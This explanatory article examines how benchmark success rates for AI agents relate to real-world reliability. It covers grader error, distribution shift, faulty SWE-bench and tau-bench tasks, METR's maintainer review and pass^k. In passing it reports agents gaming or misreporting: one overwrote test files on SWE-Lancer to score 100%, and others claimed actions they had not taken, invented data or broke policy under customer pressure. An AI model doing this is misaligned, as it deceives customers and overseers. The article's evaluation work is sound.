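# How far reliability estimates for deployed AI agents can be trusted when tasks and graders change

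## What does a reliability estimate for an agent claim?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps using tools, such as a database search or a payment system. It reads the result of each step before choosing its next action. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and process claims. Before releasing an agent, developers usually run it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a procedure for deciding which attempts succeeded, and report the share of successes. People who depend on the agent want to know how often it will fail on their own tasks, by their own standards, in the weeks ahead. The benchmark result can be used to estimate that failure rate only under conditions that a benchmark run does not check.

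### Tasks, graders and success rates

Most of the terms used here come from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Developers attempt each task several times because a model's output varies between runs. A grader decides whether an attempt succeeded. The transcript records everything the agent wrote and did during an attempt, while the outcome is the state of the environment at the end. If an agent tells a customer that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

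A task is executable if somebody can check its result by running code. For a software repair, the check is normally a test suite. For a refund, it may be a comparison of the company's records after the attempt with what they should be. Many agent tasks have no complete check of this kind, so developers combine graders. In Anthropic's example, a frustrated customer wants a refund. Code checks that the ticket is resolved, that the refund has gone through, and that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the amount within a limit. A language model scores whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

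A language model used as a grader is called a judge. Judges can grade open-ended work that a fixed rule can't, but their verdicts vary between runs, and developers need to compare them with human verdicts. The verdict treated as correct in such a comparison, often an expert's decision, is called the reference label. Reference labels can also be wrong, and for some requirements, such as the right tone in an email, two competent people may want different things.

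Developers always test a model inside a harness, the software that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's guide treats the model and harness together as the agent. Two companies using the same model can therefore have agents of quite different quality, and a company that rewrites its harness has a new agent even if the model stays the same.

The success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes task completion as the predominant measure of agent performance. However, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average success rate gives a harmless formatting error the same weight as a deleted file, and that it cannot distinguish an agent that fails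 on a predictable group of tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

### What engineers mean by reliability

Software engineers defined reliability long before there were AI agents. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook of software reliability engineering, follows the American national standard in defining it as the probability that software runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. A reliability claim is meaningless until someone has specified what counts as a failure, how much use the claim covers and under what conditions.

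*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) gives an example of a complete reliability claim. It states, with a given level of confidence, that the software has at least a 0.995 probability of running for 1,000 hours of processor time without failure in an environment described by probabilities. "The agent scores 86%" omits the confidence level, the period of operation and the environment.

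Use can be measured in units other than hours. Williams (2014), in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a set of course slides that draws on John Musa's teaching, also allows "natural units", and for an agent the obvious unit is the task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a stated number of future tasks without failure, when those tasks follow a known pattern of use. A success rate estimates this probability for one task. Extending the estimate to a hundred tasks requires a further assumption about whether failures are independent. The paper's method is restricted to sessions that start fresh, because memory and tool use can make the result of one task depend on another.

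Writers on agents often use "reliability" differently from engineers. Mohammadi and colleagues define it as consistency on repeated runs and robustness to changed inputs or errors. Rabanser and colleagues add predictability and, as a separate constraint, safety. These properties are useful to measure, but an agent can score well on one of them and still be unreliable in the engineering sense. For example, Rabanser and colleagues compute outcome consistency for a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. An agent that fails every time therefore gets a perfect 1, although an engineer would put its reliability on that task at zero.

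The specified environment in the definition includes the demands that users make. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993), an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, quantifies these demands with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of task a system will receive and the share of each. Reliability therefore depends on how the software is used as well as on the software itself. Two people can run the same program and face different probabilities of failure because one of them keeps sending the inputs that trigger a fault. Zhao (2026) makes this point about language models in the title of *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*.

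Zhao gives an example from Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. We can therefore learn little about reliability from a count of known defects unless we also know how often users run into them.

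The same reasoning applies to the choice of test tasks. Testers pick hard, varied and suspicious cases when they want to find faults, but draw cases in proportion to the operational profile when they want to know how the system will perform. Musa and Ackerman argue that if testers draw cases from this profile strictly at random, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field. If the test set has a different mix of cases, testers need to convert the measured rate to estimate the rate in the field. In their worked example, testers avoided repetitive cases and so found failures twice as fast as ordinary use would, which meant the expected failure rate in operation was half the measured one.

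Zhao places benchmarks that collect difficult tasks closer to fault-finding. Anthropic advises developers that a suite for measuring new capabilities should start with a low pass rate, while a suite for catching regressions should have a pass rate near 100%. The same agent can have both scores at once. Neither score estimates its reliability in production, because the suite's designer chose the difficulty.

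### Three inferences behind a benchmark figure

Using a benchmark score to predict how an agent will perform in deployment assumes that the grader's verdicts reflect true success, that success on test tasks predicts success on production tasks, and that present performance predicts later performance. Any one of these assumptions can fail even if the other two hold.

An executable test checks only what somebody wrote into it, so its verdict can differ from true success. This is easy to overlook because a test that runs looks objective. IEEE (2008) warns in its recommended practice on software reliability that the major problem behind field failures is deficient requirements, which tests against the specification will not catch. A test can also reject a good result. Anthropic recounts that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task as written after it found a loophole in the airline's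 policy that gave the user a better result.

IEEE addresses the step from test tasks to production tasks with an old saying, that "software learns to pass its tests". It adds that this helps the user so long as the tests adequately represent the user's actual application. Even a benchmark of real, well-built, correctly graded refund requests will give the wrong reliability figure for a company whose customers send a different mix of requests.

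Software does not wear out, but Lyu notes that its reliability can still fall over time if people abruptly change how they use it or if someone modifies it incorrectly. Agents are exposed to both risks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for documenting agents at banks and similar firms, treats reliability as a claim about stated conditions over a stated interval. It lists model updates, new tools, expanded credentials and weakened controls among the changes that can void or narrow the claim. On that view, an estimate should come with the conditions under which it stops applying. An expiry date alone would not be enough, because the agent may change the day after the test.

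Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the tasks and conditions behind an estimate and those to which somebody applies it. Three kinds matter for agents:

- The mix of tasks changes. After a holiday season, say, a larger share of refund requests involves gift cards and split payments. The agent handles each type of request as well as before, but it gets more of the difficult ones.
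- The meaning of success changes. A retailer shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, and a refund on day 45, correct last week, is now a mistake. The request and the agent's behaviour may be identical.
- The agent or its environment changes. The developer replaces the model or rewrites its instructions, or the payment system starts to return its data in another format.

The relationship between a grader's verdicts and true success can also change over time, which is called evaluator drift. A company may switch its judge to a newer model, or the agent may start writing more confident closing messages that the judge counts as proof of a completed refund. This drift can change the reported reliability even if the quality of the service stays the same.

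### Two identities

Two short formulas keep these effects apart. The first gives the true success rate p at time t:

p(t) = Σₖ wₖ(t) × sₖ(t)

Here wₖ(t) is the share of tasks of type k at time t, and sₖ(t) is the agent's success rate on that type. The sum runs over all types, and the shares add up to 1. The shares w change when the mix of tasks changes, and the success rates s change when the meaning of success, the agent, or its environment changes.

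The formula extends one used for conventional software. Zhao calculates the probability that a program fails on a single demand by adding the probabilities of all the inputs on which it fails. A fixed program either fails on a given input or does not, but an agent may succeed at a request one day and fail at the same request the next, so the formula for agents replaces the yes or no with a success rate between 0 and 1.

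Nobody can list every possible request, so a reliability estimate has to group requests into types, and its accuracy depends on how those types are chosen. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a method for assessing multi-agent systems that divides requests into non-overlapping groups, using features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the availability of evidence. Within a group, no request should be recognisably harder than another. If that holds, a developer can apply the success rate on the benchmark's easy requests to the easy requests in production. If production's "easy" requests are harder than the benchmark's, the estimate will be wrong even if the share of each type is correct.

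The second formula links true success to what a grader reports. Let the true-acceptance rate (TPR, from "true positive rate") be the share of successful attempts that the grader accepts, and the false-acceptance rate (FPR) the share of failed attempts that it accepts. A fraction p of all attempts succeed and a fraction 1 − p fail, so the share that the grader accepts is

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

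This equation needs no assumption about how the grader works. It must be possible, at least in principle, to determine which attempts really succeeded, and TPR and FPR must describe the same attempts as p. Collecting the terms in p gives q = FPR + J × p, where J = TPR − FPR is the Youden index. J is 1 for a perfect grader, so q equals p, and 0 for a useless one, such as a grader that accepts 90% of attempts regardless of quality and so gives every agent a 90% success rate. In between, J is the share of a change in the true success rate that appears in the reported rate, as long as the grader stays the same.

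### A refund agent

In this invented example, an agent handles refunds and succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. 80% of the benchmark's tasks are easy, and its grader checks the database and makes no mistakes. In production, half the requests are easy, and a judge grades them with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.95 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.20. Some months later, 35% of the requests are easy, and the judge's FPR has risen to 0.40.

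| | Benchmark | Production at release | Production later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of easy tasks | 80% | 50% | 35% |
| True success, p | 86% | 72.5% | 65.8% |
| Judge's TPR | no judge | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Judge's FPR | no judge | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Youden index, J | no judge | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Judged success, q | no judge | 74.4% | 76.2% |

The benchmark figure is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 50% = 86%. With the production mix, the same two success rates give 0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 50% = 72.5%. The 13.5-point difference comes entirely from the smaller share of easy tasks; each ten-point drop in that share lowers the success rate by 4.5 points. A larger benchmark with the same mix would not have helped. If the 86% came from 100 independent tasks, its 95% confidence interval would extend about seven points either way. With 10,000 tasks, it would extend less than one point either way, but it would still be centered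 around 86% rather than 72.5%.

At release, the judge's verdicts give a success rate of 74.4%, less than two points above the true rate of 72.5%. The judge accepts 95% of the attempts that succeed and 20% of those that fail, so it wrongly rejects 3.6% of all attempts and wrongly accepts 5.5%. Roughly one verdict in eleven is therefore wrong, but the reported rate is close to the true one because most of these errors happen to cancel. With these error rates, the two match only when true success is exactly 80%, and the reported rate is too high for weaker agents and too low for stronger ones.

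After production drifts, true success falls to 0.35 × 95% + 0.65 × 50% = 65.8%, a loss of nearly seven points, but the judged rate on the company's dashboard rises from 74.4% to 76.2%. If the judge had not changed, the dashboard would have dropped to 69.3%, showing three quarters of the decline, as J = 0.75 implies. The rise in false acceptances adds 6.9 points, more than offsetting that drop. The company cannot detect the decline from the dashboard alone, because with the original judge, an agent whose true success had improved to 74.9% would have produced the same 76.2%.

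## Does passing the test mean the work was done?

In the refund example, the benchmark's grader made no mistakes, but real executable graders accept some failed attempts and reject some successful ones. Researchers have studied these errors most closely on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can repair software, and tau-bench, which tests whether they can handle customer service.

### How the two graders work

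SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, usually a bug report, that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a patch, or change to the code. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the two sets of tests that the grader then runs. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, so they catch patches that break something else. The agent sees neither set, and its patch must pass both.

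The developers wrote the tests to check the original fix, so the tests can miss mistakes that only a different patch would introduce. The grader also runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so a patch can break a distant part of the program and still pass. A test can also reject correct patches, because it may require a detail of the original fix that isn't in the issue.

In tau-bench, the agent talks to a customer simulated by another language model and can look up and change records in a database. It must follow a policy document. At the end, the grader compares the database with the state a reference solution would have produced. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's replies for certain text.

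Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks. In the tasks it passes, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The do-nothing agent beat an agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which passed 35%. An agent that pastes the whole database into its reply would pass another 2% of the tasks, because the reply would contain the required text.

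The comparison rejects good work if the reference solution is wrong. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, describe a task in which a customer's flight is late. The airline's policy allows compensation for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, which this customer doesn't want. The reference solution sends a $150 certificate anyway, so an agent that follows the policy fails the task.

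A database comparison also misses most of what the agent told the customer. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 check full tau-bench transcripts from three models for violations such as misstating the policy, inventing data or claiming actions the agent had not taken. Depending on the model, between 27% and 78% of the attempts that tau-bench counted as successes contained a violation. This is a strict standard, since one false statement disqualifies an attempt that otherwise gave the customer what they wanted. The figures also depend on GPT-5's accuracy as a judge, and GPT-5 was one of the three models tested.

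### What maintainers think of patches that pass

Outside a benchmark, a patch needs approval from the project's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into the code. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, published a study of how often maintainers would approve patches that SWE-bench Verified's grader accepts.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by agents, covering 95 issues and five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged into their code. METR did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from, though they may have recognised some of the human ones. For each patch, the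 maintainers decided whether to merge it or request changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as a measure of how noisy such decisions are and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' success rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher according to the tests than according to the maintainers (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests about 58% of the time and that the maintainers accepted their patches about 23% of the time, or 33% after adjustment. On the adjusted averages, maintainers would reject about 42% of the patches that pass the tests, which METR describes as roughly half.

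METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also accept some bad patches, the adjusted figure overstates the agents' performance and the gap is wider. METR's error margins also treat the 68% as exact, although it comes from only 47 patches. Given sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. Reassuringly, METR got similar results when it counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met.

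The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or did not fix the fault. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core function. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Clumsy code may not bother a user who only needs the program to work, but it will bother a maintainer who has to build on it, so the size of the gap depends on which of them defines failure.

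Counting only patches that behave incorrectly gives a much lower figure. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks with an incorrect patch.

METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference comes from lines fitted to only five models and, with a standard error of 5.5 points, is not significant at the 5% level. With only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the difference changes sign.

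METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on every proposed change. All the agents' patches came from one harness, and newer models might do better. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though they would normally expect a contributor to supply them.

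### Tests that reject correct work

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that the maintainers would reject. To check this, it showed them failed patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. The check was small, and METR did not select the patches at random. Even if it had, one in 27 would be compatible with a true share of nearly one in five issues.

A larger audit found many more faulty tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers looked at each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the problems.

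In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require a particular implementation. One problem is to make a diagram-drawing tool use Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working solution whose function has a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things that the description leaves out. For one of these problems, the original developer fixed three separate issues at once. The agent is told about only one of them but has to pass the tests for all three.

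OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. That is a minimum, because the other 362 may also have faults.

Even so, 16% is well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated for Epoch AI, a research institute, in June 2025. They started from 85 problems that none of five leading agents had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. If the same share of all 85 were invalid, that would be 6% of the benchmark. They got 10% by also applying that rate to problems that only one or two of the agents had solved. They thought their standard was strict and that a looser one would lower the estimate to about 5%. OpenAI's reviewers examined more problems and found faults in a larger share of them. Part of the disagreement is probably about how much an engineer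 should be able to infer from a vague issue and the surrounding code.

After its audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed that 200 of them were broken. A separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249.

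Some of these faults favour the agent. In 9.4% of all the tasks, the engineers judged that the most common fault was a test with such low coverage that an incomplete fix could pass. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had by then reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score only 70%, so the top-scoring agent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

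On tau-bench, almost all the faults counted against the agents. Rabanser and colleagues report that the audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the tasks separately and found 25 faulty. Nine had reference solutions that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. The team learned of the earlier audit only after finishing its own, so the similar counts are good evidence that about half the tasks are faulty.

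When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the share of tasks that an agent completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 agents. This implies that the share was only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Some of the increase follows from the method, because the team developed its criteria for faulty tasks by looking at tasks that nearly every agent failed. A wrong answer key also makes an agent look overconfident when it is rightly sure of its answer. Rabanser and colleagues, who use only the tasks that passed the first audit, found that removing the others made agents' stated confidence match their results better.

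Tau-bench's developers have since corrected more than 75 tasks in a 2026 version, according to the AI tools vendor Future AGI, but they no longer update the tasks in the 2024 version. It is therefore hard to interpret a tau-bench score without knowing which version was used.

### Why the errors do not cancel

Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections need not balance out. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks and found large errors in both directions. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 points. On SWE-Lancer, another software benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. In the web-browser part of OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, websites had changed since the benchmark's release, and the grader understated one agent's success by 28 points.

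The refund company's judge, as it was at release, gave the right success rate only when true success was 80%. For any grader, wrong acceptances, FPR × (1 − p), equal wrong rejections, (1 − TPR) × p, only if

p = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

In an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, the tests are always right on 70, reject everything on 15, and accept everything on the other 15. If an agent's true success rate is the same in all three groups, the TPR is 0.85 and the FPR is 0.15.

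| True success rate | 40% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate | 43% | 50% | 78% |
| Share of acceptances that are wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 11% | 15% | 61% |

Like the refund judge, this grader overrates the weakest agent and underrates the strongest, here by twelve points. Most of its rejections of the strongest agent's work are mistakes, although only 15% of the tests reject good work. As agents improve, they fail fewer of the tasks with sound tests, so faulty tests account for a larger share of their remaining failures. OpenAI's 59.4% probably reflects the same effect.

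This example gives every agent the same TPR and FPR, but in practice these rates differ between agents even when the tests are identical. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it had information about the parameter from the software's release notes. An equally skilled model trained without this material would probably write a valid patch and fail the tests. The TPR therefore depends partly on the model's training data.

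The false-acceptance rate also varies between agents. The do-nothing agent on tau-bench never helps a customer, so its entire 38% score is false acceptance. Among real agents, the wide range Cao and colleagues found suggests that the same database check accepts far more bad work from some models than from others. METR's 24 points are an average over five particular models in one harness, so it would be a mistake to subtract them from another agent's SWE-bench score as a correction.

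### Whether benchmarks still rank agents

There is a good argument for still using benchmarks to compare models, and METR does not conclude that people should stop. A ranking can be right even if every score is wrong. If a grader has the same TPR and FPR for all agents, and the TPR is higher than the FPR, it puts the agents in the right order and only shrinks the differences between them. In the invented benchmark, where J is 0.7, a true difference of 50 points between the weakest and strongest agents shows up as 35, which is still plenty to tell them apart. METR's results are consistent with this, since newer models generally did better with the maintainers as well as on the tests.

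The argument is weaker for agents with similar scores, because small differences in their error rates can change their ranking. Zhu and colleagues report that incorrect patches had made 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard wrong. When Cao and colleagues disqualified attempts with violations, the ranking of their three models changed. Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo completed about the same share of tau-bench tasks on all five attempts. But when simulated customers pushed for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo gave in and broke the policy about four times as often as Gemini.

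Rankings also become less informative near the top of the scale. In the six months before OpenAI's audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. Because at least 16% of the problems were faulty, few sound problems were left unsolved to separate the leading agents. OpenAI argues that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

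When two agents' scores are far apart, their ranking is probably right. But a company that picks the higher-ranked agent still doesn't know how many of that agent's patches its engineers will have to send back.

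## How does success on one attempt relate to reliability over many?

Even with a perfect grader, a success rate describes single attempts. People who depend on an agent often want to know whether it will handle the same request correctly every time, or whether it can finish a long job without a fatal error, and they can't work out either from the success rate alone.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

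Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

If an agent has a 0.8 chance of success on each of eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@8) is above 0.99999, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.17. Pass@k suits work where somebody can easily check the attempts and keep one that worked, while pass^k suits work where every attempt takes effect, such as paying refunds.

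For a whole benchmark, both measures are averages over tasks. Two invented agents with the same mean success rate can get very different results:

| | Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | over 99.99% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |

For any mean success rate m, pass^k lies between these two extremes, m^k and m. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, credits the measure to tau-bench and cites its finding that an agent with a 60% success rate on one attempt may manage only 25% over repeated trials. The 25% is pass^8, the rate of success on all eight attempts. If the agent had succeeded 60% of the time on every task, pass^8 would have been below 2%, so some tasks must have been much easier for it than others.

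Pass^k measures repeated success on the same task, so it applies to a customer who keeps returning with one request, or a company that runs one job every night. The next eight customers, however, will bring different tasks. If those tasks are independent random draws, the probability of serving all eight customers well is 0.8^8, or 17%, for both agents in the table, though the second agent's failures would recur if the same customers tried again. For k varied tasks, the probability of succeeding on all of them is the mean success rate on the production mix raised to the power k, as long as failures are independent.

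### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Suppose a developer runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. The number of ways to choose k of the n runs is C(n,k), and C(c,k) of those choices contain only successes. The usual estimate of pass^k is the share of choices that contain only successes:

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Any set of k independent runs has probability p^k of containing only successes, so the fraction of all such sets that contain only successes is an unbiased estimate of p^k.

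If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, its estimated pass^8, the chance that eight runs all succeed, is C(8,8)/C(10,8) = 1/45, or 0.022. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, a framework for testing agents with simulated users, interpret this figure as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 0.8^8, or about 0.17, which is nearly eight times as high.

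The estimates differ because ten runs give very little information about the chance of eight successes in a row. The estimator can take only four values: 0 for seven or fewer successes, 0.022 for eight, 0.2 for nine and 1 for ten. If the true success rate is 0.8, these values occur about 32%, 30%, 27% and 11% of the time, respectively. Their weighted average equals the true pass^8 of about 0.17, but only one of them, 0.2, is close to it.

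Averaging over many tasks makes the estimator useful because the errors on individual tasks tend to cancel. The plug-in estimate's errors do not, because raising a rate to the eighth power magnifies lucky results more than it shrinks unlucky ones. Over many tasks with a true rate of 0.8 and ten runs each, the plug-in estimates would average 0.29. For a single task, reporting 8 out of 10 is better than reporting either estimate of pass^8.

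Agarwal and colleagues' results show how unstable the estimate is for one task. They ran a customer-support agent based on GPT-5.2 on combinations of five tasks and four customer personalities, 16 times each. The agent never failed to complete a payment or withdraw money. When it checked whether a customer was eligible for a refund, its success rate ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 across personalities, and its estimated pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. That is the difference between 14 and 15 successes in 16 runs, so one more success more than doubles the estimate. The data do not show that any personality makes the agent less reliable at this task.

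### What happened when Princeton researchers repeated and varied the tasks

Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark in which agents browse the web and work with files, and the 26 tau-bench airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. They divided reliability into four dimensions:

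- consistency: whether repeated runs of a task turn out the same way
- robustness: whether performance survives rewording, technical faults and changed data formats
- predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety: how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm that could do

The protocol calls for five runs of each task under the same conditions. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users produce. In other runs, they made tool calls fail or changed the format of dates and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules.

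Outcome consistency is the average over T tasks of the formula that the first part of this reference introduced:

C = (1/T) × Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Here p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the runs all agree and 0 if they split evenly. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give only 0.04. Prompt robustness is the accuracy on reworded instructions divided by the accuracy on the original ones, with a maximum of 1:

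R = min(accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1)

A higher success rate does not by itself raise either score, so both can be misleading when read alone. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent answers only 12.9% of questions correctly but has an outcome consistency of 0.84 because it nearly always fails. The three agents with the highest overall reliability scores have the same outcome consistency, with accuracy between 68% and 80%.

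Accuracy and consistency are more informative together. Because (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p + 4p², the average of p² over tasks is

pass^2 = m − (1 − C)/4

where m is the mean success rate. On the tau-bench tasks, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 20.5% and 0.761 for a much older model. The consistency scores are close, but after a correction for the small number of runs, GPT-5.2 has about a 53% chance of succeeding twice at the same task and Claude 3 Haiku has about a 12% chance.

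These two pages appear to use three runs per task instead of five. GPT-5.2's 60.3% equals 47 successes in 78 attempts, or three attempts at each of 26 tasks. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no number of successes out of 130 rounds to 60.3%. With three runs, a task on which the agent succeeds half the time scores 0.33 on average instead of the intended 0, so the published scores make the agents look more consistent than they are.

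#### Consistency

Outcome consistency was modest for all models. It ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averaged over both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The time and computing they used also varied, especially on GAIA.

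Consistency also varies with the type of task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists overall consistency scores, which include the agent's actions and costs, of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on tau-bench. One possible explanation is that the customer service tasks in tau-bench leave the agent fewer choices than the open-ended web research in GAIA.

The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. They warn that agents may be less consistent in practice, since developers sometimes need a higher temperature for the best accuracy.

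#### Robustness

Rewording affected some agents much more than others, with average prompt robustness ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. GPT-5.2's score of 0.872 on tau-bench means its success rate fell from 60% to about 53% when customers made the same requests in messier language. Claude 3 Haiku scored a perfect 1 because its success rate did not fall, although that rate was only 20.5%.

Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for technical faults, but the test was milder than it sounds. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery respectively. Only 10.5% of the faults would remain after all three retries, so an agent would see a failure in about 2% of its calls.

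#### Predictability

Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence is closer to their success rate, but a well-calibrated model may still be just as confident on the tasks it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues test for this by calculating how often an agent is more confident about a success than about a failure. Guessing would score 0.5, and the agents' averages range from 0.54 to 0.75. On tau-bench, scores generally improved with newer models, but for most of these models a company still could not have raised the success rate much by sending the least confident cases to a person. On GAIA, scores stagnated, and some of the latest models did worse than their predecessors.

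#### Safety

Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones. GPT-4o flagged a violation in about 5% of GPT-5.2's tau-bench tasks and 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's. The researchers did not check GPT-4o's verdicts against human judgments, so these percentages are less certain than the others. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good behaviour in most cases does not hide rare but severe harm.

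### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues mainly found that reliability improved only slightly over two years while accuracy rose steadily. This result depends partly on how they define reliability. Their overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and an agent can do well on some of these while failing most of its tasks. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but the overall score only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent already scores 0.69, which leaves little room for improvement. In the engineering sense of reliability, however, newer agents have improved a great deal.

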